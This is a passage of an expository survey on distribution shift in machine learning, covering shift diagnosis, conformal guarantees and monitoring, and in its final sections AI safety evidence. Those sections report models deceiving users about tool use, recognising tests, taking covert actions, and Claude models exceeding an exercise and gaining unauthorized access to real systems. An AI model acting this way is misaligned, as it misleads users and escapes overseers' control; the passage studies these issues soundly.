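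Jin and Rothenhäusler cite earlier analyses in which the differences left after adjusting for inputs had roughly this directionless pattern. On three real datasets from multiple sites, their methods estimated averages at a new site more accurately than reweighting did. They also improved the coverage of uncertainty intervals where adjusting for covariate shift alone had made them too narrow.

The model fails when a shift targets one particular relation. For example, the link between animals and backgrounds can break while the share of indoor images stays the same, and an estimate based on that share would then give δ = 0. The method also estimates the size of the likely change but not its direction. It can help a developer decide how much to trust a prediction, but gives little guidance on which robustness method to use.

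### Measuring diversity and correlation shift

A few target labels make diagnosis much easier. In the kidney example, the two explanations differ most for patients with normal blood pressure, of whom 56% have the disease under label shift and 12.5% under covariate shift. Suppose the second clinic tests ten of these patients and infers label shift if at least four have the disease. The inference will be right 91% of the time under label shift and 97% of the time under covariate shift. But this assumes that one of the two explanations is true, whereas most tools for real shifts are meant to measure how much of each type is present.

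Ye and colleagues do this for diversity shift and correlation shift. Let z be a value of some feature that does not determine the label, and let p and q be the training and target distributions. S contains the values that occur in only one distribution, and T contains those that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz.

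Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. The square root reduces the weight of feature values that are rare in either distribution. In the set with linked backgrounds, half the images are indoors. Cats make up 0.9 of the indoor images and 0.1 of the outdoor ones, and both shares become 0.5 in the balanced target set. The target set has no new backgrounds, so diversity shift is 0, and correlation shift is ½ · (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.8) = 0.4.

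For real images, nobody has a list of the relevant features, so Ye and colleagues estimate them:

1. They train a network to tell training examples from target examples. It reduces each image to eight numbers and then uses these together with the label, so it can pick up features whose link to the label has changed.
2. They estimate how common each combination of the eight numbers is in each dataset, by placing a small bell curve on every example and adding the curves up. They do the same within each class, and use Bayes' rule to obtain P(y|z).
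3. They assign combinations with a density near zero in either dataset to S and the others to T, then approximate the integrals from 10,000 sampled points.

The procedure was tested on digits whose colour agreed with the label 10% of the time in training and at varying rates in the target data. The middle column gives the formula's value if colour is the only feature that changes.

| Agreement in target data | Correlation shift by the formula | Estimate |
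|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.00 |

The estimates are somewhat low but in the right order. When Ye and colleagues instead added a new colour, blue, to the target digits, estimated diversity shift rose to 0.93 and correlation shift stayed at zero. The earth mover's distance, a general measure of the distance between datasets, stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 across the five rows of the table.

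The procedure requires labelled target data. It cannot detect label shift, because it balances the classes first. New features can also hide a changed correlation. If every target image contained snow and no training image did, the two datasets would have no feature combinations in common. Correlation shift would then be zero by definition, even if the link between animal and background had reversed.

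A positive result is also hard to act on. Ye and colleagues found some correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, although the two sets look alike, and suggest using such estimates to choose a method. But Miller and colleagues showed that accuracy on ImageNet-V2 follows accuracy on ImageNet almost perfectly. Ordinary training may therefore still be a good choice there. The method rankings in OoD-Bench are also too unstable to show which alternative would be better.

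### Splitting a loss of accuracy

A developer may care less about how far the distributions differ than about why a particular model got worse. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduce a method for this, called DISDE. Let P be the training distribution and Q the target distribution, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on input x in each. DISDE compares them on a shared distribution S, made up of inputs that are common in both:

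error on Q − error on P = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

From left to right, the three parts measure a harder mix of familiar inputs, a change in the labels of the same inputs, and errors on inputs that were rare or absent in training. The shared distribution has density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Developers can avoid estimating p and q separately by training a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs, then giving most weight to examples that could plausibly have come from the other dataset.

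Applied to the simple rule in the kidney example, the formula gives these changes in error, in percentage points:

| Part | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Harder mix of familiar inputs | +1.9 | +1.9 |
| Changed labels for the same inputs | −5.4 | 0.0 |
| Rare or new inputs | −4.5 | +1.1 |
| Total | −8.0 | +3.0 |

The second row distinguishes between the two explanations. However, DISDE only explains the change in one model's error and doesn't identify which model would be best. Under label shift, the simple rule's error falls by eight points, so a developer looking for failures would have no reason to replace it, although the corrected rule does even better.

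Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on models that predict from census data whether someone has a job. They created three problems with known causes, and in each the diagnosis pointed to a different remedy:

| Training data | Target data | Main cause of the loss | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | Changed labels for the same inputs | Add education | 61% to 70% |
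| Only people aged 25 or under | All ages | Rare or new inputs | Collect data on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under | All ages | Changed mix of inputs | Reweight existing data | 69% to 80% |

The two age problems look similar, but reweighting can help only if the training data include some older people. Each remedy worked, but these results don't show that every alternative would have failed. In the West Virginia case, DISDE also could not identify education as the missing variable, so an analyst would have had to guess that from knowledge of the job market.

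DISDE can also explain why a robustness method fails. On satellite images from later years, DANN did no better than ERM. Cai and colleagues found that its invariance penalty reduced the performance loss from changed representations, but the relation between representation and label became less stable, which cancelled the benefit.

Tigre and Souto apply the same split to language models that simulate consumers in market research. A simulated panel may contain the wrong mix of people, or it may give the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting can fix the mix if the panel includes enough people of each kind, but finding and correcting wrong answers requires answers from real people.

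*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) extends DISDE to find the inputs for which P(Y|X) has changed most. The method fits one model to the training data and another to the target data, weighting both towards inputs that the two datasets share, and uses a small decision tree to locate where the models' predictions differ. For an income model moved from California to Puerto Rico, the predictions differed greatly for college-educated people in business and educational jobs. A developer could collect more labels for that group instead of sampling the whole population.

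### When training and target inputs do not overlap

DISDE compares labels only for inputs that both distributions contain. If the training data include no foggy images, they do not determine P(Y|X) for those images, so DISDE cannot compare their labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that concept shift, as usually defined, has no fixed value in this case. Its method, DataShifts, instead compares each target input with nearby training inputs.

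DataShifts pairs the two sets of inputs by optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto the other while minimizing a quantity that is mainly the average distance between paired inputs. A small extra term in this quantity ensures that there is only one best pairing. Covariate shift is the minimum value of the quantity. Concept shift is the average distance between the label distributions of paired inputs. In practice DataShifts compares single labels, so if the labels are 0 and 1 and differ in 30% of pairs, the estimated concept shift is 0.3.

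Chen and Xia prove that

target error ≤ training error + L_h · L′ · (covariate shift) + L · (concept shift).

Here L_h limits how quickly the model's output can change with its input, while L′ and L limit how quickly the loss can change with the output and the label.

They tested the bound on a contest to predict the heat stability of enzymes, training on 60 enzyme families and testing on 120 others. The bound was usually slightly above the actual error, and it attributed much of the error to concept shift between families. On PACS, the bound was much looser, though it rose and fell with the actual error during each training run.

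Noisy labels can look like concept shift. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, two paired inputs of the same true class will have different labels 37.5% of the time, even if nothing has changed. Chen and Xia prove that the resulting overestimate of concept shift is limited by the error that no model could avoid. The overestimate is therefore small when the inputs nearly determine the label, but in medical and economic data they often don't.

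The result also depends on which inputs count as similar. In raw pixels, a cat on a sofa may be closer to a dog on a sofa than to a cat on a lawn. Pairing inputs by background would make a broken spurious correlation appear as concept shift, whereas a representation that captures the animal would pair cats with cats and show only covariate shift. Similarly, West Virginia and Maryland differ by a concept shift if the table omits education, but may differ mainly by a covariate shift if the table includes it. The type of shift therefore depends on what the developer records and how the model represents it, as well as on the two populations.

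A developer with labelled target data can also compare the candidate methods directly. Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled validation set from the target distribution helped considerably. A diagnosis is most useful when none of the candidates would fix the problem, for example when the table lacks an important variable.

### What a developer can know before the shift

All of these tools use target data, so they diagnose a shift that has already happened. Before deployment, a developer can only estimate which types are likely.

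Liu and colleagues provide the most systematic evidence for tabular data. They compared 22 methods on census and traffic data, mostly with training and target data from different places. Accuracy dropped by more than eight points in 169 pairs of training and target data. In 87.2% of those pairs, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the drop, according to DISDE. (The paper's introduction gives the share as 80%.) The table shows seven examples. R² again measures how closely the models follow accuracy on the line.

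| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy, points | Share due to changed P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving home, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
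| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

Accuracy on familiar data was a much better guide to accuracy on shifted data when a change in P(X) caused most of the loss. This weakens the case for one strong default on tabular data, which relies partly on accuracy on the line, the linear relationship between the two accuracies. But it is not enough to choose another method, and the ranking of methods varied considerably even among shifts dominated by P(Y|X).

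The 87.2% figure may overstate how common changes in P(Y|X) are, because it covers only shifts that caused a large loss and so omits covariate shifts that did little damage. The change from 2010 to 2017, for example, falls below the eight-point threshold. Liu and colleagues constructed the shift between age groups artificially, because changes in P(Y|X) dominated almost all the natural shifts they examined.

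They suggest that tables often omit things that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions, while an image or text usually contains most of what determines its label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which covers 7,650 shifts between places, makes the same distinction and warns that training data for tables may reveal little about the target distribution. The claim about images rests on argument rather than a count of shifts. Even if it is true, it would not make ordinary training safe for images, because a model can still rely on backgrounds.

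A developer with data from several past environments can look for more specific evidence. With labelled data from five hospitals, for example, they can apply DISDE with each hospital in turn as the target, to find which changes caused performance to drop between hospitals. CACM's tests for how an attribute relates to the label also use only training environments, but they fail if the environment is correlated with the causal features.

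Past environments are useful only if the next one differs in a similar way. For public health coverage, a change in P(Y|X) caused 62% of the loss between two states but only 13% between two years. A developer who had studied only differences between states would probably have expected the wrong type of change over time. Some methods use past labelled domains to learn how accuracy falls as the data change. Garg and colleagues report that these methods can also become ineffective when the new shift is of a different kind.

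Even relevant experience may be too limited to rule out other types of shift. Suppose a model has moved to ten new hospitals and every move brought only covariate shift. If the next hospital comes from the same pool, the chance of a different type of shift could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

How certain the developer has to be about the type of shift depends on how much a mistake would reduce accuracy. In the kidney example, correcting for class frequency raises accuracy by two points under label shift and lowers it by twelve under covariate shift. The correction therefore improves expected accuracy only if the probability of label shift is above 12/14, or about 86%.

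## What can be guaranteed after a shift

A developer who cannot predict what kind of shift is coming may still want a guarantee about the model, for example that its error rate will stay below 20%. Statisticians can prove such guarantees, but each one holds only for certain shifts.

| Kind of guarantee | What it promises | Shift it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a set of distributions | A limit on average loss | Any shift to a distribution in the set |
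| Conformal prediction | A list of labels that usually contains the true one | None |
| Reweighted conformal prediction | The same | Covariate shift, with a known change in P(X) |
| Ranking of past environments | A limit on error in the next environment | Any shift typical of past environments |

### The worst case over a set

Distributionally robust optimization picks the model whose highest average loss over a set 𝒬 of possible target distributions is as low as possible:

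min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ ℓ(θ; X, Y) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ is the loss. If the target distribution belongs to 𝒬, the average loss in deployment cannot exceed the inner maximum. GroupDRO is the version in which 𝒬 contains every mixture of the known groups.

A version that needs no group labels includes in 𝒬 every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the training distribution. If a model has a 10% error rate, all its errors might fall in the same half of the population, so its worst-case error for α = 50% is 20%. The worst-case error rises to 50% for α = 20% and to 100%, which guarantees nothing, for α = 10%.

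In general, the worst-case error rate is the average error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%, so a model with a lower average error never has a higher worst-case error. A developer who cares about error rates therefore has no reason, under this guarantee, to prefer a robustness method to the most accurate model. To change the ranking, the developer has to rule out some of these subpopulations, for instance by naming the groups that matter.

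The developer must also estimate the worst case from data. If a model misclassifies five of 50 held-out photographs of outdoor cats, the observed error is 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 20% at the 95% confidence level.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a prediction set, a list of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It works in three steps:

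1. Take n labelled examples that the model did not train on, called the calibration data. Score each one by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label.
2. Sort the scores and find the one in position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 examples, this is the 90th smallest. Call it c.
3. For a new input, list every label whose score would be at most c.

If c is 0.7, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the model assigns an image probabilities of 60% for cat, 35% for dog and 5% for fox, the set is {cat, dog}.

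If the new example comes from the same distribution as the 99 others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This argument works for any model, though a poor model produces longer lists.

The guarantee is an average over all inputs, so a classifier can meet it while relying on a spurious correlation. On images like its training set, the classifier that judges cats and dogs by the background could meet a 90% target with one label per image. On the balanced test set, its coverage (the share of prediction sets that contain the true label) would fall to 50%.

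*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by weighting each calibration example by q(x)/p(x), the density of its input in the target data divided by that in the training data. The covariate-shift estimate in the kidney example used the same weights. The guarantee holds if P(Y|X) has not changed and the developer knows the weights. For an input unlike any in the calibration data, the method lists every label, so the guarantee still holds but the prediction is uninformative.

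Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) developed a version for label shift. The coverage guarantee can fail if the version used doesn't match the shift. If the simple rule in the kidney example gives one label per patient, its coverage equals its accuracy. A clinic that assumed label shift when covariate shift had occurred would therefore promise 88% coverage when the actual coverage was 77%.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) shows that under other shifts, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new scores. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. If it is 0.15, a 90% coverage guarantee falls to 75%. But the scores depend on the true labels, so the developer needs labelled target data to measure the distance.

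### What happened to coverage in 2020

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* tested the basic version on business orders during the COVID-19 pandemic. The tasks were to predict eight fields of an order, such as the payment terms. The study trained LightGBM models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July, and tested them on later records. Every task had more than 35,000 calibration examples, so sampling error was negligible. The table gives average coverage in percent over 50 training runs, for a target of 90%.

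| Field to predict | Possible labels | Coverage, February to July | Coverage after July | Reliance on the top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8 | 13.7 | 54.2% |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 93.5 | 21.8 | 50.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6 | 12.4 | 47.3% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2 | 72.7 | 48.8% |
| Delivery terms of an item | 13 | 95.0 | 83.7 | 28.9% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0 | 81.4 | 23.9% |
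| Delivery terms of an order | 13 | 95.5 | 87.0 | 23.7% |
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 42.6% |

On the three worst tasks, the lists became shorter as coverage fell sharply, so their length did not signal the loss. Three standard shift detectors detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their signal strength hardly correlated with the loss of coverage (rank correlation at most 0.19).

For shipping conditions and sales groups, the models relied most on the sales document number, and only about 2% of these numbers appeared in both the old and new data. A developer might have spotted this weakness in advance. But new document numbers cannot fully explain the losses, because a similar test on records from 2018 and 2019 produced losses 6 to 143 times smaller.

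The last column of the table shows how much of the model's total reliance on its inputs falls on the most important one, a warning sign that needs no target data. Its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83 across the original eight tasks and 0.85 when eight more were added, making 16 tasks from nine fields. However, four of the eight added datasets had no real shift, so their models were unlikely to fail even if they relied heavily on one input. On the original tasks, the correlation was also much weaker for neural networks (0.43) and random forests (0.30).

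The best repair depended on the task. A scoring rule that penalizes long lists cut the loss for sales groups from 73.5 points to 10.4, but raised it for shipping conditions from 60.4 to 67.8.

The study also tried adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It requires the true label after each prediction and uses it to update the permitted miss rate a:

new a = a + γ · (0.1 − miss),

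where miss is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. A miss lowers a by 0.9γ and makes the next lists longer, while a hit raises a by 0.1γ. The two balance only when there are nine hits for every miss, so long-run coverage approaches 90% under any shift.

On the three worst tasks, this restored between 48 and 72 percentage points of coverage. But the lists for sales groups then contained 74% to 89% of the 459 groups, too many to be useful. The long-run guarantee also does not apply to individual predictions, since a system could meet it by listing every label for nine out of ten predictions and no label for the tenth.

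### Ranking whole environments

A developer with data from many past environments can apply the same ranking argument to the environments themselves. Suppose a model has run at 19 hospitals outside its training data. If the next hospital comes from the same pool, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions in a ranking by error, so it has a 5% chance of being the worst. The developer can therefore guarantee, with 95% probability, that the error there will be no higher than the highest error at the first 19.

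This guarantee doesn't require diagnosing the shift. It covers changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X), as long as they are typical of the differences between such hospitals. But it is weak when there are few hospitals, even if each has many patients. With four past hospitals, there is a 20% chance that the next will be worse than all of them. The guarantee fails if something changes at every hospital at once, as in a pandemic.

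### How choosing a method weakens the promise

Each of these guarantees holds only for a certain class of shifts, and the developer can rarely be certain that the coming shift will belong to that class. If a guarantee holds with 99% probability for shifts in the class, and the coming shift has a 95% probability of being in the class, the developer can count on success in only about 94% of cases (0.99 × 0.95). The method may also work for some shifts outside the class, but the guarantee does not cover them.

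The 95% is usually the less reliable of the two numbers because it comes from judgement or a few past cases. After ten similar hospital moves, there could still be a 26% chance of another type of shift, which would make the assured figure 0.99 × 0.74, or about 73%.

Comparing methods on the calibration data lowers confidence further. Suppose a developer computes a 99% guarantee for each of five methods on the same data and adopts the method with the lowest guaranteed error. The chance that at least one guarantee is wrong can be as high as 5%, and the lowest is especially likely to be wrong. The developer's confidence therefore falls from 99% to 95%, or to about 90% after allowing for the class of shifts. Using half of the data to choose the method and the other half to compute the guarantee avoids this loss, but the smaller calibration set usually makes the guarantee less precise.

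OOD-Chameleon, a selector that learns from past tasks, picked a suitable method in roughly four out of five tasks, but this average does not guarantee success on every kind of task. The average would be the same if the selector always succeeded on four equally common kinds of task and always failed on a fifth. A hospital whose data were of the fifth kind would then get an unsuitable method every time.

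Average losses have the same weakness. An average gap of three points from oracle selection could mean no gap on nine tasks and a 30-point gap on the tenth. A company that deploys thousands of models may reasonably judge a selector by its average, since good and bad choices partly offset each other, but a hospital that deploys one model needs evidence about tasks that closely resemble its own.

### Alarms for rising error

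A developer can promise to detect when a model loses accuracy, rather than promise that it will stay accurate. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) develops a way to do this for models that keep updating themselves on unlabelled target data, building on Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for fixed models.

The alarm compares two quantities. One is the model's error on familiar data before deployment, R₀. The other is its average error since deployment began,

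R̄_t = (1/t) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_t),

where R_k is the error of the version in use at step k on the data arriving at that step. The developer sets a tolerance ε, such as five points. From the data, the monitor computes an upper bound U on R₀ and a lower bound L_t on R̄_t, and raises the alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε.

The lower bound has to hold at every step simultaneously. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on 100 separate days of data, would have a more than 99% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct simultaneously with probability 1 − α_test. If U is correct with probability 1 − α_source, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most α_test + α_source.

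When true labels arrive after each prediction, this result requires only that the loss has a fixed range and that the observations are independent. It holds for any shift and any model. It limits false alarms, which protects the developer from needless retraining, but it does not limit missed alarms or guarantee users that an alarm will sound in time.

Averaging errors over the whole deployment can greatly delay an alarm. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 steps and then 40% after a sudden shift. Even with no sampling error, the average takes another 200 steps to exceed 15%. If the shift came after 10,000 steps, it would take 2,000. Restarting the monitor every month would shorten the delay, but each restart brings a new risk of a false alarm. If that risk is 5% per month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%.

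Without labels, the monitor needs a substitute for the error. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty, which is 1 minus its highest probability, and flag inputs on which it exceeds a threshold. For error rates, the idea behind their bound is roughly

error on target data ≥ share of target inputs flagged − share of familiar inputs flagged although the model was right.

If the monitor flags 40% of target images, and 4% of familiar images were flagged but correctly classified, the error rate on the target images is at least 36%. Adaptation can make a model more confident overall, so the monitor resets the threshold for each new version of the model, using stored labelled examples from before deployment.

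The bound assumes that, on average, the share of inputs that the monitor flags even though the model is right does not rise after the shift by more than the share of errors that the monitor misses. Fog could violate this assumption by making a model unsure about pedestrians it still recognizes, which might cause a false alarm. A broken spurious correlation causes the opposite failure, as it does with ATC. The model that relies on the background stays confident, so the monitor flags no more images than before. The missed errors make the assumption easier to satisfy, and the bound stays correct but is far too low.

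Schirmer and colleagues report that their alarm reliably detected harmful shifts, without false alarms, across a range of datasets and adaptation methods. An alarm is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, unless the developer also checks some true labels.

### From accuracy to behaviour

For general-purpose models, a shift can change what the system tries to do as well as how often it is right. In an early demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

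This is called goal misgeneralization, where a system keeps its abilities after a shift but uses them for the wrong goal. The cause is similar to that in the cat and dog example. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward in every training level, so training could not distinguish them. A monitor that looks for hesitation or clumsy play would find nothing wrong, because the agent pursued the wrong goal competently.

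Statistical guarantees can still apply to a model's behaviour if someone can recognize misbehaviour. The developer gives each response a loss of 1 if it shows the misbehaviour and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is the rate of misbehaviour. With a language model, the hard part is obtaining inputs that resemble those it will receive in deployment.

### Forecasts from past conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's approach to this problem, called Deployment Simulation:

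1. Take a random sample of conversations that users had with an earlier model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Let the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
4. After release, count again in real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

They studied four releases of GPT-5 models in ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4 they used simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results. An earlier approach, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only some of the 20. In the 13 cases where the two methods could be compared and the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 and the earlier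 approach in seven.

Forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three of the releases. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall as simulation. Simulation had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially.

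The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, due to changes in what users asked.

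This is encouraging evidence about small shifts, since both sets of conversations came from the same product within a few months. Williams and colleagues also tested a larger shift by starting from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time. Old conversations can still be useful, but the WildChat conversations were also ordinary chats.

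Replaying past conversations reveals little about uses that do not yet exist. For example, if a new model can manage a bank account for the first time, no past conversation contains that situation. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of robustness to such jumps in capability. Their main study also excluded business customers, direct access by software developers, and conversations with attached files.

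Testing can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If the sample contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as three per million at the 95% confidence level. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 300 cases a day.

AI agents are harder to simulate, because their actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to imitate the responses of an agent's tools. When this model had the original record, a matching copy of the code and other aids, a model that compared the imitations with real sessions picked the imitation as real 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without the aids, the figure was 11.6%. The test covered only programming by OpenAI's own employees, whose past sessions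 were available to copy.

### Whether safety training carries over

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, be honest and stay within their instructions. It is hard to test whether this training still works in a new setting, because the test is itself a new setting and the model may recognize it as a test. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition in GPT-5.2. The first column of figures shows how often another copy of the model, when asked, classified a session as a test. The second shows how often the model's own reasoning mentioned that its alignment was being tested, and the third shows how often its reasoning dealt with how its work would be checked.

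| Setting | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The distribution shift between ordinary safety tests and real use is large, and the model can detect it. Its good behaviour in a test might depend on recognising that it is being tested, much as an image classifier's answer might depend on the background.

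In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. They then tested it in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, which suggests that the training carried over well. But the model often noticed that it was being tested, and their experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. The study also evaluated only one kind of training, so it gives developers little basis for choosing between methods.

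Incidents that go beyond a test's intended limits are another kind of evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyberattack safeguards that Anthropic adds to its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations.

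Nine in 43 is 21%, but allowing only for sampling error, the true rate for this exercise could be between about 11% and 35%. The figure applies only to this exercise, because in ordinary use such tasks are rare and the safeguards are on. Still, this result shows that a model can behave well in common settings and misbehave often in an unusual one. Determining which kind of safety training would have prevented the misbehaviour would require comparing differently trained models in the same exercise.

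### A company's claim and an outside review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. The previous rating was "very low", as ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Part of Anthropic's case is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general would probably have been noticed. It combines four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. The strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the four lines fail independently. If each missed one problem in five, all four would miss one in 625 if their failures were independent, but as many as one in five if they failed together.

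Misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts corresponds more directly to a distribution shift. Anthropic treats it separately and judges its expected harm to be low, but lists as a limitation that such misbehaviour may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

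The evaluation organization METR reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They considered the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

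The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. If they are right about the main reason the risk is low, that conclusion could stop being true as soon as Anthropic trains a more capable model.

### Operating limits or continuing evidence

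One response to these difficulties is to guarantee performance under fewer conditions. A carmaker can restrict automated driving to dry roads and clear weather, and hand control back to the driver in other conditions. The assumption about which shifts can occur then largely holds by design. If fog makes up 5% of driving time and sensors recognize 98% of it, the system drives in unrecognized fog 0.1% of the time. A 99% guarantee for clear weather then becomes a guarantee of about 98.9% over all the time the system drives, compared with 94% if it could not recognize fog and kept driving in it.

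Operating limits work best when a device can check them. A sensor can detect fog, and a hospital's software can reject images from an unknown scanner. Neither can directly detect a change in P(Y|X), such as a new treatment that alters the risk for patients whose records look the same as before. To detect such a change, the hospital must keep collecting outcomes.

A developer can limit a general-purpose model's access to tools as well as its inputs. An agent that cannot reach the internet cannot attack outside systems, whatever its goals, so this guarantee does not depend on predicting its behaviour. But the restriction may fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake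 had connected the models to the open internet.

Looking for such failures afterwards is also unreliable. Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found all four again and no others of similar severity.

The opposing view is that nobody can yet give useful guarantees for general-purpose models, so developers must rely on evidence that they keep updating. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught a model to do well on those tests.

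This view fits the evidence on language models better than a promise about all future uses. But evidence from deployment arrives only after the behaviour has occurred. A company can correct a rise in calculator hacking within days, but even one irreversible failure may be too many. Where such a failure is possible, limits on what the system can do are worth having even if the developer cannot estimate how likely the failure is.

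A developer can also combine the two approaches by starting with narrow limits and widening them as evidence accumulates. After 300 supervised uses without a serious failure, the rate of serious failures is below 1% at the 95% confidence level, and after 3,000 it is below 0.1%. These figures apply only to uses like those already observed. If an agent completes 3,000 sessions without internet access and is then given access, the earlier sessions provide little evidence about how it will use the internet.
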